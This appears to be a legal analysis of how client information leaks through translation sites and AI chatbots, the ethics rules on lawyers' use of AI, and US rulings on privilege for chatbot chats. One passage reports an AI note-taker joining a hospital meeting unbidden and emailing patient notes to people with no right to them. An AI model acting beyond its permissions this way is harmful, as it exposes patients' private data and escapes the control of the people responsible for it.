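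Users would also have had trouble finding out who ran the site. Slator traced the domain name, first registered in 1996, through two translation companies to Emerge Media of Chicago, which bought it in 2012. Emerge also owned Podcasts.com, Bands.com and an online games directory, and other accounts had described its chief executive as a domain investor. Under the older ethics opinions on outsourcing, lawyers were supposed to check a provider's references and perhaps inspect its premises, but probably no one did so here.

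### Earlier warnings

A similar leak had come to light in Japan more than two years earlier, in February 2015, when the security company LAC said that emails entered into a free translation website could be read online, along with their translations. The Japan Times' *Email translated in free online service made accessible to everyone* (2015) reports at least 30 confirmed cases, involving central government offices, banks and manufacturers. One email, apparently from a bank employee, suggested that a specific transaction had gone through. The site did not belong to Google or Yahoo.

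One of the exposed emails was about a seminar abroad that an official at Japan's Internal Affairs and Communications Ministry was planning with an employee of a large electronics manufacturer. The official confirmed the email was genuine, but thought the manufacturer had probably put it through the translation site. If so, the official had done nothing wrong and could have done little to prevent it. Lawyers face the same risk whenever they write to someone who reads another language. Even if their own office avoids free translation sites, the client, the other side or a foreign court expert may paste the letter into one.

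Text could also leak on its way to the translator. *Machine translators may leak confidential information*, from the security company Zscaler, describes a test of a December 2014 version of a desktop dictionary made by the Chinese company Youdao. The tester wrote a two-line note from an associate at an invented law firm, asking for advice about a client facing a lawsuit over pornography on a work computer. When the tester highlighted the note, the program sent it word for word to Youdao's server without encryption, so anyone intercepting traffic on the same network could have read it. By default, the program also seemed to translate whatever word was nearest the mouse pointer, so a lawyer could send out a client's words just by resting the mouse on them. The lawyer might well believe that the translation happened on their own computer.

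In *Privacy Issues in Online Machine Translation Services* (May 2016), Kamocki and O'Regan gave a commercial reason to expect privacy problems. They wrote that free translation sites largely provide "translation in exchange for data", which the sites can use to improve their software or for other commercial purposes. Translate.com, for example, used volunteers to try to get better translations of its customers' text.

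Some warnings went too far. In April 2016, a witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that any government text a public servant puts into Google Translate becomes Google's property, according to the record on openparliament.ca (2016). The terms that SC Magazine quoted the following year gave Google a worldwide license to use, store, modify, publish and distribute what people uploaded, but not ownership of it. Translate.com's terms contained a similar license. This distinction matters less for a professional bound to secrecy, because a company with permission to publish a client's letter can do so without breaking its own terms, even if the client still owns the letter.

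### Five ways for text to get out

The Translate.com incident and those that followed it had different causes, so they call for different precautions. Removing a sharing button, for example, won't stop an employee who ignores the rules.

| Mechanism | How the text gets out | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Publication by the service | The provider puts users' text on pages that anyone can open | Translate.com; apparently the Japanese site |
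| A user's sharing setting | The user creates a public link, perhaps without realizing who can find it | Shared ChatGPT conversations, 2025 |
| Unauthorized entry of data | Someone gives a tool information without permission to do so | Norway's welfare agency; child protection in Victoria; flood victims in New South Wales; a Dutch medical practice; an Ontario hospital |
| A software or security fault | Weak security or a bug lets other people see the text | Youdao's dictionary; ChatGPT, 2023; Kings of Translation, 2023 |
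| Reproduction by a model | A model trained on the text repeats it to someone else | Researchers' extraction experiments |

An incident can have more than one cause. For instance, if Statoil's rules barred employees from using the free site, someone broke those rules by entering text there before it was published.

### Shared conversations in search results

In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT conversations began appearing in Google's search results, much as Translate.com's pages had. ChatGPT users can create a link that lets anyone who has it open a conversation. At the time, they could also tick a box to make the conversation discoverable by search engines. Journalists at Fast Company found thousands of these conversations on Google, some about people's health and private lives. OpenAI removed the option almost immediately, saying it gave people too many chances to share things by accident.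 The company also worked to get the pages removed from search results.

Users had chosen this, at least formally, whereas Translate.com's users had only chosen to use the site. But a person could easily tick the box without realizing what it would do. Removing the option also didn't make the links private. A lawyer who sends a colleague a link to a chat about a client still depends on nobody forwarding it, and would do better to paste the answer into an internal message.

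### Staff who had no permission

Norway's welfare agency, Nav, has told people who wrote to it in languages other than Norwegian that it may have put their documents through public translation tools. It did not have the data processing contracts that European law requires with the companies behind the tools. Nav did not report that anybody had seen the documents, but it called the practice a breach of data protection rules, notified the Norwegian regulator and stopped using the tools. It now uses only suppliers with which it has valid agreements, though the translation may still be automatic.

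A case in Victoria, Australia, had more serious consequences. In December 2023, the state's Department of Families, Fairness and Housing reported that a child protection worker had used ChatGPT to help draft a report for the Children's Court. The case concerned a young child whose parents faced charges relating to sexual offences. The state information commissioner's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) found that the worker had entered personal information about the case, which disclosed it to OpenAI, outside the department's control. It also found that the draft contained inaccuracies that played down the risk to the child.

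OVIC found that the department had failed to take reasonable steps to ensure that personal information was accurate and to protect it from unauthorized disclosure. It ordered the department to block staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools. Sending the information to OpenAI was itself a disclosure, so the commissioner did not need to show that it had reached anyone else. This is stricter than the everyday view that a secret has leaked only when somebody reads it.

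The upload in New South Wales involved many more people. The state's Reconstruction Authority runs a program that buys back, rebuilds or raises homes in the Northern Rivers region after the 2022 floods. Between March 12 and 15, 2025, a former contractor uploaded to ChatGPT a spreadsheet with more than 12,000 rows of information about applicants, according to iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT*. The authority announced the breach over six months later, on a public holiday, and estimated that it affected up to 3,000 people. Its later notice, *Resilient Homes Program data breach*, put the number at 2,031.

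The NSW Reconstruction Authority said in its first notice, *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*, that there was no evidence that any of the information had become public, but that this "cannot be ruled out". It probably could not say more, because it could examine its own copy of the spreadsheet and search the internet for the contents, but could not inspect OpenAI's computers. If the contractor used a consumer account and never deleted the chat, OpenAI would have kept the spreadsheet throughout those six months, and might have trained on it.

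Medical staff have done the same on a smaller scale. In August 2024, the Dutch data protection authority said it had received several reports of breaches in which employees had entered personal data into chatbots. One employee at a general practitioner's office had entered patients' medical data, against the employer's rules. Like the Victorian commissioner, the authority treated the entry of the data as the breach, and it called sharing such data with a technology company a serious violation of the patients' privacy.

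In September 2024, an AI note-taker, Otter, joined an online meeting where physicians at an Ontario hospital were discussing their patients. It belonged to a physician who had left the hospital the year before. The software joined automatically because the recurring invitation was still in the physician's personal calendar and it had permission to join meetings it found there. It then emailed notes to everyone on the invitation list, including some people who no longer worked at the hospital. Ontario's privacy commissioner treated the incident as a privacy breach.

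This could have happened at any hospital or law firm with an outdated invitation list. The hospital had not approved the tool, and the physician who installed it was not at the meeting. The breach disclosed information to the AI company, and the software also sent the notes to people who had no right to them. It would have helped to take the physician off the invitation, or for someone in the meeting to notice the unfamiliar participant and remove it, but a rule against pasting patient information into chatbots would not have helped.

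Public agencies and hospitals often have to report breaches, and they have privacy officers and network logs that help them notice one. A freelance translator who pastes a contract into a free chatbot has no privacy officer, and the client will probably never know. These cases therefore don't show that agencies and hospitals are more careless than law firms or translators, and the number of published incidents is a poor guide to how often professionals put confidential material into these tools.

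### Faults in software and security

Somebody else's mistake can expose client text even when a professional follows every rule. On March 20, 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. The cause was a bug in open-source software that ChatGPT used to store data temporarily. OpenAI said that other users active at about the same time might also have seen the first message of a new conversation. It also said the bug may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. Italy's data protection authority cited the breach when it temporarily blocked ChatGPT at the end of that month.

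ChatGPT bases a chat's title on its content. If a lawyer asks for help with a named client's divorce petition, the title alone may well reveal both the client's name and the divorce.

Translation companies, including paid ones, have had security failures too. *Global Document Translation Service Exposed Highly Sensitive Records Online* (Fowler, 2023) describes a database of 25,601 records that anyone could open without a password. Invoices and other references linked it to Kings of Translation, a provider based in New York. The database contained tax filings, passports, driver's licenses, birth and marriage records, business documents and denied visa petitions from customers around the world. In years of security research, Fowler had never seen such a wide range of documents in one database.

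Fowler notified the company, which did not reply, but by the next day the public could no longer open the database. Fowler did not know how long the records had been open and did not suggest that criminals had taken them. Customers of Kings of Translation had paid for their orders, and their passports still ended up in an open database. Much of the advice after the Translate.com affair amounted to paying a translation company instead of using a free site, and this case shows that paying does not ensure confidentiality. A business account may stop the provider from using a text for its own purposes, but it can't guarantee that the provider will protect its database with a password.

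### Client data in another user's answer

None of these incidents involved a model learning one client's information and repeating it to another user. In the ChatGPT bug of 2023, people saw the titles of each other's chats because of a mistake in ordinary software, not because the model had memorized them. The two problems could look much alike to a user, which may be one reason people fear that the chatbot will repeat what they tell it.

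It would be hard to confirm that a chatbot had revealed a client's information from its training data. The person who received the answer would probably not recognize the client, and the client would never see the answer. Chatbots also invent convincing names, diagnoses and contract terms, so a realistic detail proves little. An investigator would need to match the answer to the original document, show that the document was in the training data, and rule out both a bug and a public copy the model could have learned from.

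The extraction experiments don't settle whether AI models reveal private text they were trained on. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues checked the text they extracted from ChatGPT against a very large collection of text from the internet. That method can confirm that a model has memorized a public web page, but it would miss a private letter, because the letter would not be in the collection. An AI company could run a better test by searching its models' answers for passages from the customer chats it trained them on.

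## When may a lawyer put client information into an AI tool?

American lawyers may generally put client information into an AI tool if they have checked how the provider will protect that information. The authorities disagree about whether lawyers must ask the client first. The American Bar Association requires informed consent for at least some tools, and Florida recommends it more broadly. A California statute that takes effect on January 1, 2027, bars lawyers from using some tools for client information and has no exception for client consent.

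### What Formal Opinion 512 requires

The ABA's ethics committee published Formal Opinion 512 on July 29, 2024. It applies the existing Model Rules, and its confidentiality section starts with much the same weighing of risks and safeguards as the 2017 opinion on email. Whether a lawyer may put client information into an AI tool depends on the client, the matter, the task and the tool.

The committee wanted lawyers to think about people inside the firm as well as outsiders, as 2Civility's *Breaking Down the ABA’s Guidance on Using Generative AI in Legal Practice* points out. This is less obvious, since colleagues may normally discuss a client's case. The committee was worried about self-learning tools, its term for generative AI tools that learn from the data they take in. Its reasoning goes roughly like this:

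1. A lawyer enters one client's information, say the lowest settlement the client would accept, into a tool that only the firm uses.
2. The tool learns from it.
3. A colleague working for someone else asks a similar question, and the figure turns up in the answer. The firm may have barred that colleague from the first client's file because of a conflict of interest.
4. The colleague doesn't know where the figure came from, and passes it to another client or puts it in a court filing.

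The committee therefore concluded that a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering information about the representation into such a tool. A lawyer who only wants ideas and enters nothing about a client doesn't need consent.

To give informed consent, the client must hear:

- why, in the lawyer's best judgment, the tool is worth using;
- what kinds of client information the lawyer will disclose;
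- how large the risk is, including the risk that later users will see the information;
- how other people might use it against the client;
- what the client gains.

The committee rejected general, boilerplate clauses in engagement letters. A sentence such as "the firm may use artificial intelligence" gives the client almost none of the information on that list. But the committee also called the engagement agreement a logical place to discuss AI, so it must have been objecting to vague clauses, not to using the letter. A paragraph that names the tool, the documents and the risk might well be enough, although the committee didn't provide sample wording.

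Lawyers also have to know who can see what they enter, so they must read and understand the tool's terms of use, privacy policy and related contracts, or consult someone who has. In its section on supervision, the committee repeats checks from older opinions on cloud storage: whether the provider has an enforceable duty to keep the information confidential, whether it will tell the lawyer about a breach or a legal demand, and whether it keeps the information or claims rights in it. The answers differ a great deal between a provider's consumer and business accounts.

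### Does the consent rule cover every tool?

The confidentiality section links the consent requirement to self-learning tools, but the communication section, a few pages later, does not limit it to them. In its example of when a lawyer must raise AI with a client unprompted, the client must know in advance and give informed consent if the lawyer proposes to put information about the representation into "the GAI tool" (GAI is the committee's abbreviation for generative AI). Read alone, this example covers every generative AI tool, including one whose provider never trains on what it receives.

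Readers have understood the opinion both ways. 2Civility, the website of the Illinois Supreme Court's commission on professionalism, describes it as requiring consent for self-learning tools and gives ChatGPT as an example. *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework*, an article in the ABA business law section's own *Business Law Today*, describes it as recommending consent before lawyers use client confidences in generative AI tools, without limiting this to self-learning tools.

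The narrow reading seems better. The example in the communication section refers back to the confidentiality section, which suggests that the committee was repeating its rule and left out the qualifier. It would also be odd to tell lawyers to assess each tool's risks so carefully if they needed consent regardless of the result. However, the 2008 outsourcing opinion supports the broad reading, because it required consent whenever a firm lacked effective supervision and control over the outside helper, and no law firm supervises OpenAI. A cautious lawyer can follow the broad reading without breaking the narrow one, but this requires many more conversations with clients.

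### Is "self-learning" the right test?

Zuva's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* calls the passage on self-learning tools the ABA opinion's "most problematic and impactful section" and tries to clarify it. Zuva sells AI software to lawyers, so it would lose business if they had to ask for their clients' permission to use it. But Zuva is right that the term "self-learning" causes problems.

A chatbot can learn from a prompt only if the provider later trains a model on it, so whether ChatGPT counts as self-learning may depend on a user setting. The ABA's distinction could therefore apply differently to two lawyers using the same model. The most practical reading is probably that a tool is self-learning if anyone may use the lawyer's input to train a model that other people will use.

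Even on that reading, the test misses the most likely way for information to cross from one matter to another inside a firm. Suppose a firm buys a tool whose provider promises never to train on the firm's data, then connects the tool to all its files. A lawyer asks for typical settlement terms, and the tool finds another client's agreement and copies from it. No model has learned anything, but the tool has searched a folder it should not have been able to open. This is a more direct route to the same harm than training, because the tool can copy from the document itself, whereas a trained model would have to have memorized it.

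Another possible objection is that the ABA never demanded consent for ordinary email or cloud storage, where an outside company also holds client files. On the opinion's account, a self-learning tool differs because it absorbs the information and perhaps repeats it to somebody else. A storage company doesn't use a client's letter that way. This is a good reply for a consumer account with training switched on, but a much weaker one for a business account whose provider neither trains on the text nor shows it to other customers. For that kind of account, the comparison with cloud storage seems fair, even though the software has to process the text's meaning.

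In a footnote to the consent requirement, the committee wrote that the requirement rests on the risks and capabilities of the tools available at the time, and that changes in the technology may alter it. The footnote doesn't specify who decides when that has happened. A lawyer who concludes in 2026 that using today's tools no longer requires consent may be right, but would have to persuade a disciplinary board after the fact. Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework* reports that in August 2026 a New York City Bar committee called for a national framework on AI in the Model Rules.

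### California's guidance and AI agents

California's State Bar, which licenses and disciplines the state's lawyers, first published practical guidance on generative AI in November 2023. Under that version, as quoted in Katten's *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice*, a lawyer must not enter confidential client information into a tool without adequate protections, and "must anonymize client information". It was hard to see how anyone could use AI to review a contract under that instruction, since the names and terms are essential to the document.

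On August 22, 2025, the California Supreme Court directed the State Bar to consider moving its guidance on AI into the comments on the state's conduct rules, and consider what to add about AI agents. The bar's ethics committee (COPRAC) watched live demonstrations of agents, then rewrote the guidance and drafted comments. Mohebbi and Brewer presented the new guidance to the bar's trustees in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (2026), and the trustees approved it in May 2026.

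The new version's confidentiality section is more flexible and no longer requires lawyers to anonymize. A lawyer must not enter confidential information into a tool that may present "material risks to confidentiality or security" unless the client gives informed consent to those risks. Under this section, the lawyer doesn't need consent for a tool that presents no material risk, whether or not anyone would call it self-learning, but does need it for a tool with weak security, even if the provider never trains on anything. This avoids the worst problem with the ABA's term, but the lawyer must still judge which risks are "material".

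To make that judgment, a lawyer should take reasonable steps to understand how the product collects, uses, stores and discloses what users enter. The guidance suggests reading the terms, privacy policy or vendor documents, and in some cases consulting a security expert. Relying on "generalized marketing assurances," such as a promise of "enterprise-grade security," is not enough. Because products change, the lawyer also has to reassess them periodically.

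The guidance distinguishes three kinds of AI system: a tool that sees only what the lawyer types or uploads, a tool connected to other programs and data, and an agent that acts on its own, perhaps with continuing access to files. The more access and autonomy a system has, the more care its use requires. The guidance warns that a badly configured agent could disclose information "across different matters", the same problem that arises with shared folders.

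Lawyers therefore have to limit what an agent can open, and monitor it. They must not let it send client information outside the firm on its own, by email, court filing or data transfer, "without appropriate safeguards and human review". For example, an agent could draft a reply to opposing counsel but would have to wait for approval before sending it.

The ban is aimed at transmissions such as messages and filings, but an agent running on a provider's computers also sends client text to the model every time it reads a file. Reviewing each of those transfers would defeat the purpose of an agent, so the guidance presumably doesn't mean to require it and leaves them to the general rule on material risks. A lawyer who approves an agent for the whole mailbox is then making one judgment for all of the firm's clients, including any who have forbidden AI.

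Under the guidance, lawyers must follow a client's instructions that restrict the use of AI. Without such instructions, their duty to inform the client is very light, because they "must consider" only whether to tell the client that they intend to use AI, how they will use it, and what the benefits and risks are.

### The proposed comments on six rules

COPRAC approved draft comments on March 13, 2026. They leave the text of the rules alone and add or change comments on six of them:

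| Rule | What the proposed comment adds |
|---|---|
| 1.1, competence | Professional judgment over all aspects of using technology, including inputs and outputs |
| 1.4, communication | Continuing evaluation of whether to tell the client about AI |
| 1.6, confidentiality | A definition of "reveal" that includes some uses of AI |
| 3.3, candor to courts | Checking that cited authorities exist and are accurate |
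| 5.1, managing lawyers | Firm policies on AI |
| 5.3, nonlawyer staff | Instruction and supervision in using AI |

The comment on Rule 1.6 matters most here. As LawNext (2026) quotes the March draft, to "reveal" information included exposing it to an AI tool where this created a "material risk" of access, retention or use inconsistent with the lawyer's duty, whether by the system or by another of its users. Public comment closed on May 4. COPRAC revised the draft in June, and the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes the result. Exposure now counts as revealing only if it creates "a substantial risk" that the information may be used inconsistently with the duty. The lawyer should consider:

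- how the technology works, including whether it retains data or uses the data to train models;
- what security measures protect the data;
- whether unauthorized users or third parties may get access.

This gives a usable answer to a question the older rules leave open, which is whether typing something into a machine reveals it to anyone. Under the June wording it sometimes does, even if no human reads it. It follows that a lawyer who uses a well-protected tool reveals nothing and so doesn't need consent for disclosure. "Substantial" also sounds like a higher bar than "material", so COPRAC appears to have moved in the lawyers' favor. However, the approved guidance still uses "material", and a tool could in principle present a material risk that isn't substantial.

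The June version may not be final either. Comments on it closed on August 6, and the State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page lists the AI amendments as open for comment again until January 12, 2027, so the wording in that round may differ from June's. The California Supreme Court will then make the final decision.

Under California's conduct rules, comments are guidance for interpreting the rules and are not themselves a basis for discipline. A comment on "reveal" would probably still influence a case brought under Rule 1.6. But LawNext, a legal technology blog, went too far in expecting the amendments to make AI duties "part of the enforceable rules", in contrast to the advisory guidance.

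The draft comment on communication with clients became vaguer between March and June. The March draft required a lawyer to tell the client about AI if it presented a significant risk or materially affected the scope, cost, manner or decision-making of the representation. The June draft keeps the duty to evaluate but drops this threshold for disclosure. Morris (2026), in *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC’s June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals*, asked for a threshold to be restored, arguing that without one lawyers will either disclose every routine use or disclose nothing. This seems right, since a lawyer can consider all the listed factors and still not know whether to tell the client.

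Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* also objects that the term "agentic AI" appears nowhere in the draft, although the court had specifically asked for it. LawNext replies that the duties to verify and supervise cover agents implicitly. One advantage of COPRAC's approach is that a comment that names no particular technology won't go out of date as quickly. But a firm can't tell from a general duty to supervise which folders it should close to an agent. Morris, who supports the proposals overall, suggested adding examples of controls to the comments, such as access based on a person's role, approved data sources, and human approval before an agent sends anything important outside the firm.

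### A statute without a consent exception

While COPRAC was revising its comments, the legislature passed its own rule, Senate Bill 574, which Governor Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) reports that the law applies from January 1, 2027.

An earlier version, described in a California Senate analysis, required lawyers to keep confidential information out of "public" generative AI systems. California already had a similar standard for judges. "Public" is a poor test because ChatGPT is open to anyone who subscribes, but strangers can't ordinarily read a user's chats.

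Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), a lawyer may not enter confidential, personal identifying or other nonpublic information into a generative AI system unless access to it is restricted to the lawyer and to "persons authorized by the attorney under obligations to protect the confidentiality of the information". GovBuddy's summary still describes a ban on "public" systems, so it is worth reading the statute itself.

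The State Bar's guidance lets a client who understands the risk allow the lawyer to use a risky tool, but the statutory section makes no exception for client consent when people outside the arrangement have access. The two rules are compatible only if the lawyer satisfies both. While the bill was pending, Morris warned that lawyers might have to reconcile several tests with different triggers.

It isn't clear how the access test applies to a provider's employees. With a business account, the lawyer could argue that signing the contract authorized them and that the contract obliges them to keep the information confidential. This is harder to argue for a consumer account whose terms let contractors read chats to improve the product. The contractors may well have signed confidentiality agreements with the provider, but the lawyer authorized them, if at all, only by clicking a button. The law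 firm Holland & Knight, whose alert Carolino quotes, thinks the statute might rule out some publicly available consumer tools. The statute doesn't mention training or retention. A provider that trains on client text might still fail the test if the resulting model could repeat the text to other users, but a court would have to decide that.

The broad definition of personal identifying information includes dates of birth, medical and financial information, account numbers, and the addresses and phone numbers of parties and witnesses. A witness's phone number falls within the definition even if it is publicly listed.

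The statute also requires a lawyer who uses generative AI to disclose that use to the court for all documents submitted. It doesn't specify whether this includes a summary the lawyer used to prepare but didn't submit. If it does, an opponent may learn from the disclosure that a chatbot provider could have a copy of something useful.

### Other states and other countries

Florida's Opinion 24-1 came out in January 2024, before the ABA's. It recommends that lawyers obtain the client's informed consent before using a third party's generative AI program if doing so would disclose confidential information. It suggests that running the program within the firm reduces the concern. Florida's opinion covers more tools than the ABA's narrow reading, since every cloud AI tool involves a third party, but it recommends consent rather than requiring it.

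Texas's Opinion 705, issued in February 2025, relies mainly on precautions and doesn't make client consent a general condition. It builds on the state's earlier opinion on cloud storage, which told lawyers to understand the technology, read the terms, find out what protection exists, consider whether to add more, watch for news of security problems and train their staff.

North Carolina takes a different approach, in which the need for consent depends on the task. Its 2024 Formal Ethics Opinion 1 allows a lawyer to give client documents to an outside company's AI program after making sure that the program is sufficiently secure, and advises against putting client-specific information into publicly available tools. The lawyer doesn't need to tell the client about using AI for ordinary jobs such as legal research. But if the lawyer delegates a substantive task to the tool, the opinion treats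 this like outsourcing legal work to a nonlawyer, which requires the client's consent in advance. A lawyer may therefore need consent even when the tool is very secure.

New guidance is still being published. The New York State Bar Association's 96-page *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on October 31, have separate guidelines on consent, confidentiality, and AI that records and transcribes conversations.

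In England and Wales, the guidance focuses on the choice of tool. Under their conduct rules, solicitors may disclose a client's affairs if the client consents or the law requires or permits it. The Law Society's guide to generative AI advises them, as a basic rule, not to put confidential data into free online tools, but is less restrictive about tools covered by a proper contract. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, warns its members to be extremely vigilant not to share privileged or confidential information with a language model system. A barrister who followed that warning literally would hardly ever use one for client work.

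In its October 2025 guide to generative AI, the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe (CCBE) expects lawyers to keep client data out of a tool unless suitable safeguards are in place. It could give little general guidance on client consent, because national laws differ on whether a client can give it. French lawyers treat professional secrecy as absolute, and on the traditional view even the client can't release a lawyer from it. German lawyers normally don't need the client's consent to share secrets with an outside provider, but they do if the service is used directly for a single matter. Under that rule, a German lawyer probably needs consent for an AI document review bought for one lawsuit, but apparently not for a chatbot used for all clients.

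Canadian law societies base their rules on a model code that, similar to the American rule, permits disclosure if the client has expressly or impliedly authorized it. In its 2024 white paper, the Law Society of Ontario tells lawyers and paralegals to find out how a tool handles information before giving it any client information.

| Authority | Is consent needed? | For which tools? | What must the lawyer check? |
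|---|---|---|---|
| ABA Opinion 512 | Yes, and a boilerplate clause won't do | Self-learning tools; on the broad reading, all generative AI | Terms and privacy policy; who has access; sensitivity of the information |
| California guidance | Yes, if there is a material risk | Any tool that presents one | Collection, use, storage and disclosure; an agent's access to files |
| California SB 574, from January 2027 | Consent doesn't lift the ban | Tools where access isn't restricted to authorized people bound to confidentiality | Who can get at the information, and under what obligation |
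| Florida 24-1 | Recommended | Third-party programs that receive confidential information | Retention, sharing and self-learning; the provider's duties |
| Texas 705 | Not as a general condition | n/a | Terms, existing protection, known security problems |
| North Carolina 2024 FEO 1 | Yes, for substantive tasks | Any tool that performs them | Whether the program is sufficiently secure |
| England and Wales | Emphasis is on the tool | Guidance warns most strongly against free online tools | Contract and control over the data |
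| CCBE | Depends on national law | n/a | Whether safeguards are in place |
| Canada | Express or implied authority | Any tool that receives client information | How the tool handles information |

The American opinions differ less than they appear to in the table. All would let a lawyer use a well-protected tool for at least some client work, and none would approve of putting a client's file into a free chatbot that trains on it. They disagree about the tools in between, which are the ones small firms can afford.

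### A sole practitioner and a divorce file

*Can Small-Firm Lawyers Use AI Without Compromising Client Confidentiality?* (Diab, 2026) describes lawyers at small firms who find ChatGPT and Claude useful and fairly cheap, but aren't sure whether they may upload client documents. For example, a sole practitioner in Sacramento might have a divorce client whose file contains 300 pages of emails, bank statements, a letter from the client's therapist and meeting notes. The lawyer subscribes monthly to a general-purpose chatbot and would like it to write a four-page summary.

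The lawyer first has to find out whether their AI account is on consumer or business terms. Some paid plans, including ChatGPT Plus and Claude Pro, are on consumer terms, and a sole practitioner who signed up with a credit card probably has one of these.

If a lawyer puts a client's file into ChatGPT Plus with the original settings, OpenAI may train on the file, and its staff and contractors may read parts of it. The tool is self-learning on any sensible reading of Opinion 512, so the lawyer would need the client's informed consent. The lawyer would also need it under the California guidance, because training and human review on these terms look like material risks. Until the end of December 2026, the client can agree to those risks. From January 1, 2027, the lawyer also has to show that everyone with access is authorized and bound to confidentiality, which would be difficult because OpenAI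 asks users in its terms not to enter sensitive information.

Turning off training helps a lawyer comply with the ABA's rule, at least on the narrow reading. But authorized staff can still look at chats to investigate abuse or answer a legal demand. Under the new statute, the lawyer would still have to explain who those people are, and might not have a good answer.

A business account is a much better choice. The provider promises not to train on the file unless the customer agrees, and the lawyer can cite the contract when asked who may see the file. Before uploading anything, the lawyer should check the contract for the retention period, the rules on human review, the subcontractors and how the provider will respond to a subpoena. If the terms are adequate, the lawyer can reasonably conclude that there is no material risk and that the guidance doesn't require consent, though the broad reading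 of Opinion 512 would still require it. Asking the client takes a few minutes, and in a divorce there is a strong practical reason to ask, because a client who learns later that a technology company received the therapist's letter may be furious even if the lawyer broke no rule.

If the lawyer does ask for the client's consent, the request has to be specific to this file and this tool. The lawyer would name the provider and explain which documents it will receive (the bank statements and perhaps the therapist's letter), how long it will keep them, and who there could read them. The lawyer should also tell the client that the other spouse's lawyers might try to get the stored copy, and that whether they would succeed depends on privilege. The lawyer would then explain the benefit, perhaps three fewer billed hours, and offer to read the file without the tool instead.

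The lawyer should leave some of the file out in any case. The summary may not need the therapist's letter or the account numbers. If a court has sealed a document or restricted who may see it, the client's consent can't lift the restriction. The lawyer should also upload only this file rather than connect the chatbot to the office's whole document folder, which holds every other client's papers.

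In Tampa, the same lawyer would be advised to ask the client first, whichever account the lawyer used. In Raleigh, the lawyer would have to decide whether summarizing a file is an ordinary task or a substantive one. A summary used only to find documents seems ordinary. If the lawyer plans to advise on settlement from the summary without rereading the file, the tool is doing part of the legal work, and the lawyer should get the client's agreement beforehand.

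## Do courts treat a prompt as a disclosure to an outsider?

American courts disagree about whether typing something into a consumer chatbot counts as telling an outsider, and the answer depends partly on which protection the user wants to keep. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York held that a client's chats with Claude were not privileged. Several other courts have let people withhold chats they used to prepare their own cases. These are all trial-level rulings, which don't bind other courts, and the person typing was not a lawyer in any of them.

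### United States v. Heppner

In October 2025, a grand jury indicted Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors in GWG Holdings of more than $150 million. Earlier that year, after it was clear he was the target of the investigation, he had used Claude to write reports on his possible defense, covering both the facts and the law. FBI agents searched his home when he was arrested and seized material including about 31 documents that recorded these exchanges.

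His lawyers claimed privilege. They argued that he had typed in information they had given him, made the documents in order to talk to them, and later shared the contents with them. They conceded that they had not told him to use Claude. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled for the government on February 10, 2026, and published his reasons a week later.

A communication is privileged if it is between a client and a lawyer, they meant to keep it confidential and did, and its purpose is to obtain or provide legal advice. Rakoff found at least two of these three conditions missing, and perhaps all three.

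In the judge's view, the privilege claim failed simply because Claude is not a lawyer. He also considered the argument that typing into Claude is more like using a cloud-based word processor than talking to somebody. He replied that using a word processor doesn't make a text privileged either, and that privilege requires "a trusting human relationship" with a professional who owes the client duties. That is right, but storing a privileged letter in a cloud-based word processor doesn't normally destroy the privilege, even though another company holds the text. His reply doesn't explain why a chatbot should be different.

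On confidentiality, Rakoff relied on Anthropic's February 2025 privacy policy. He read it as notice to users that Anthropic collects their prompts and Claude's answers, trains on them, and may disclose data to third parties, including regulators, and in connection with litigation even without a subpoena. He concluded that a user who had agreed to this could not reasonably expect confidentiality.

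His account of training may be too broad, because Anthropic then trained on consumer chats only in limited cases. Anthropic's right to disclose data would probably have led him to the same conclusion. Still, an argument based on one company's consumer terms doesn't automatically apply to a business account, where the provider promises more.

Rakoff thought the third condition, the purpose of the chats, was perhaps "a closer call". Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude to talk to them. But they hadn't suggested it, so Rakoff asked whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude itself, which disclaimed giving any when prosecutors asked it. If the lawyers had directed him to use Claude, Rakoff wrote, it might arguably have functioned like a highly trained professional acting as the lawyers' agent. He cited *United States v. Kovel*, a 1961 decision that extended privilege to an accountant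 who worked for a law firm. He didn't decide the point, so lawyers who tell clients to use a chatbot can't be sure from this ruling that the chats will be privileged.

The passage that should worry lawyers most is a footnote in which Rakoff wrote that, even if some of what Heppner typed had been privileged, giving it to Claude and its maker waived the privilege, as telling any other outsider would have. The footnote deals with information that was privileged to begin with, as a client's letter to a lawyer usually is, while the rest of the opinion is mainly about whether the chats were ever privileged. But the footnote is brief and answers a point that Heppner's lawyers had made only in passing.

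The government got the documents from Heppner's home under a search warrant, not from Anthropic, so zero data retention would not have kept them from the FBI. But it might have given his lawyers a better argument about confidentiality.

### Four rulings that protected the user

Rakoff also refused work product protection, the US rule that shields material prepared for litigation. Heppner's lawyers had neither prepared the documents nor asked for them, and the documents didn't reflect the lawyers' strategy when Heppner wrote them. Rakoff held that the documents had never been work product, so he didn't need to decide whether using Claude would have forfeited the protection. JD Supra's *Still in the Blast Zone* points out that this was not a finding of waiver.

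Other judges have decided that question in the user's favor. On the day Rakoff ruled from the bench, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti (2026), in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.*, refused to make a plaintiff in Michigan hand over everything about her use of AI in her lawsuit. Sohyon Warner was representing herself and had used ChatGPT. The companies she was suing had asked too late, which was reason enough to refuse, but Patti also reasoned that her prompts were her own preparation for the case, which work product protection can cover even when a person has no lawyer. She hadn't waived that protection, he found, because waiver requires disclosure to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one.

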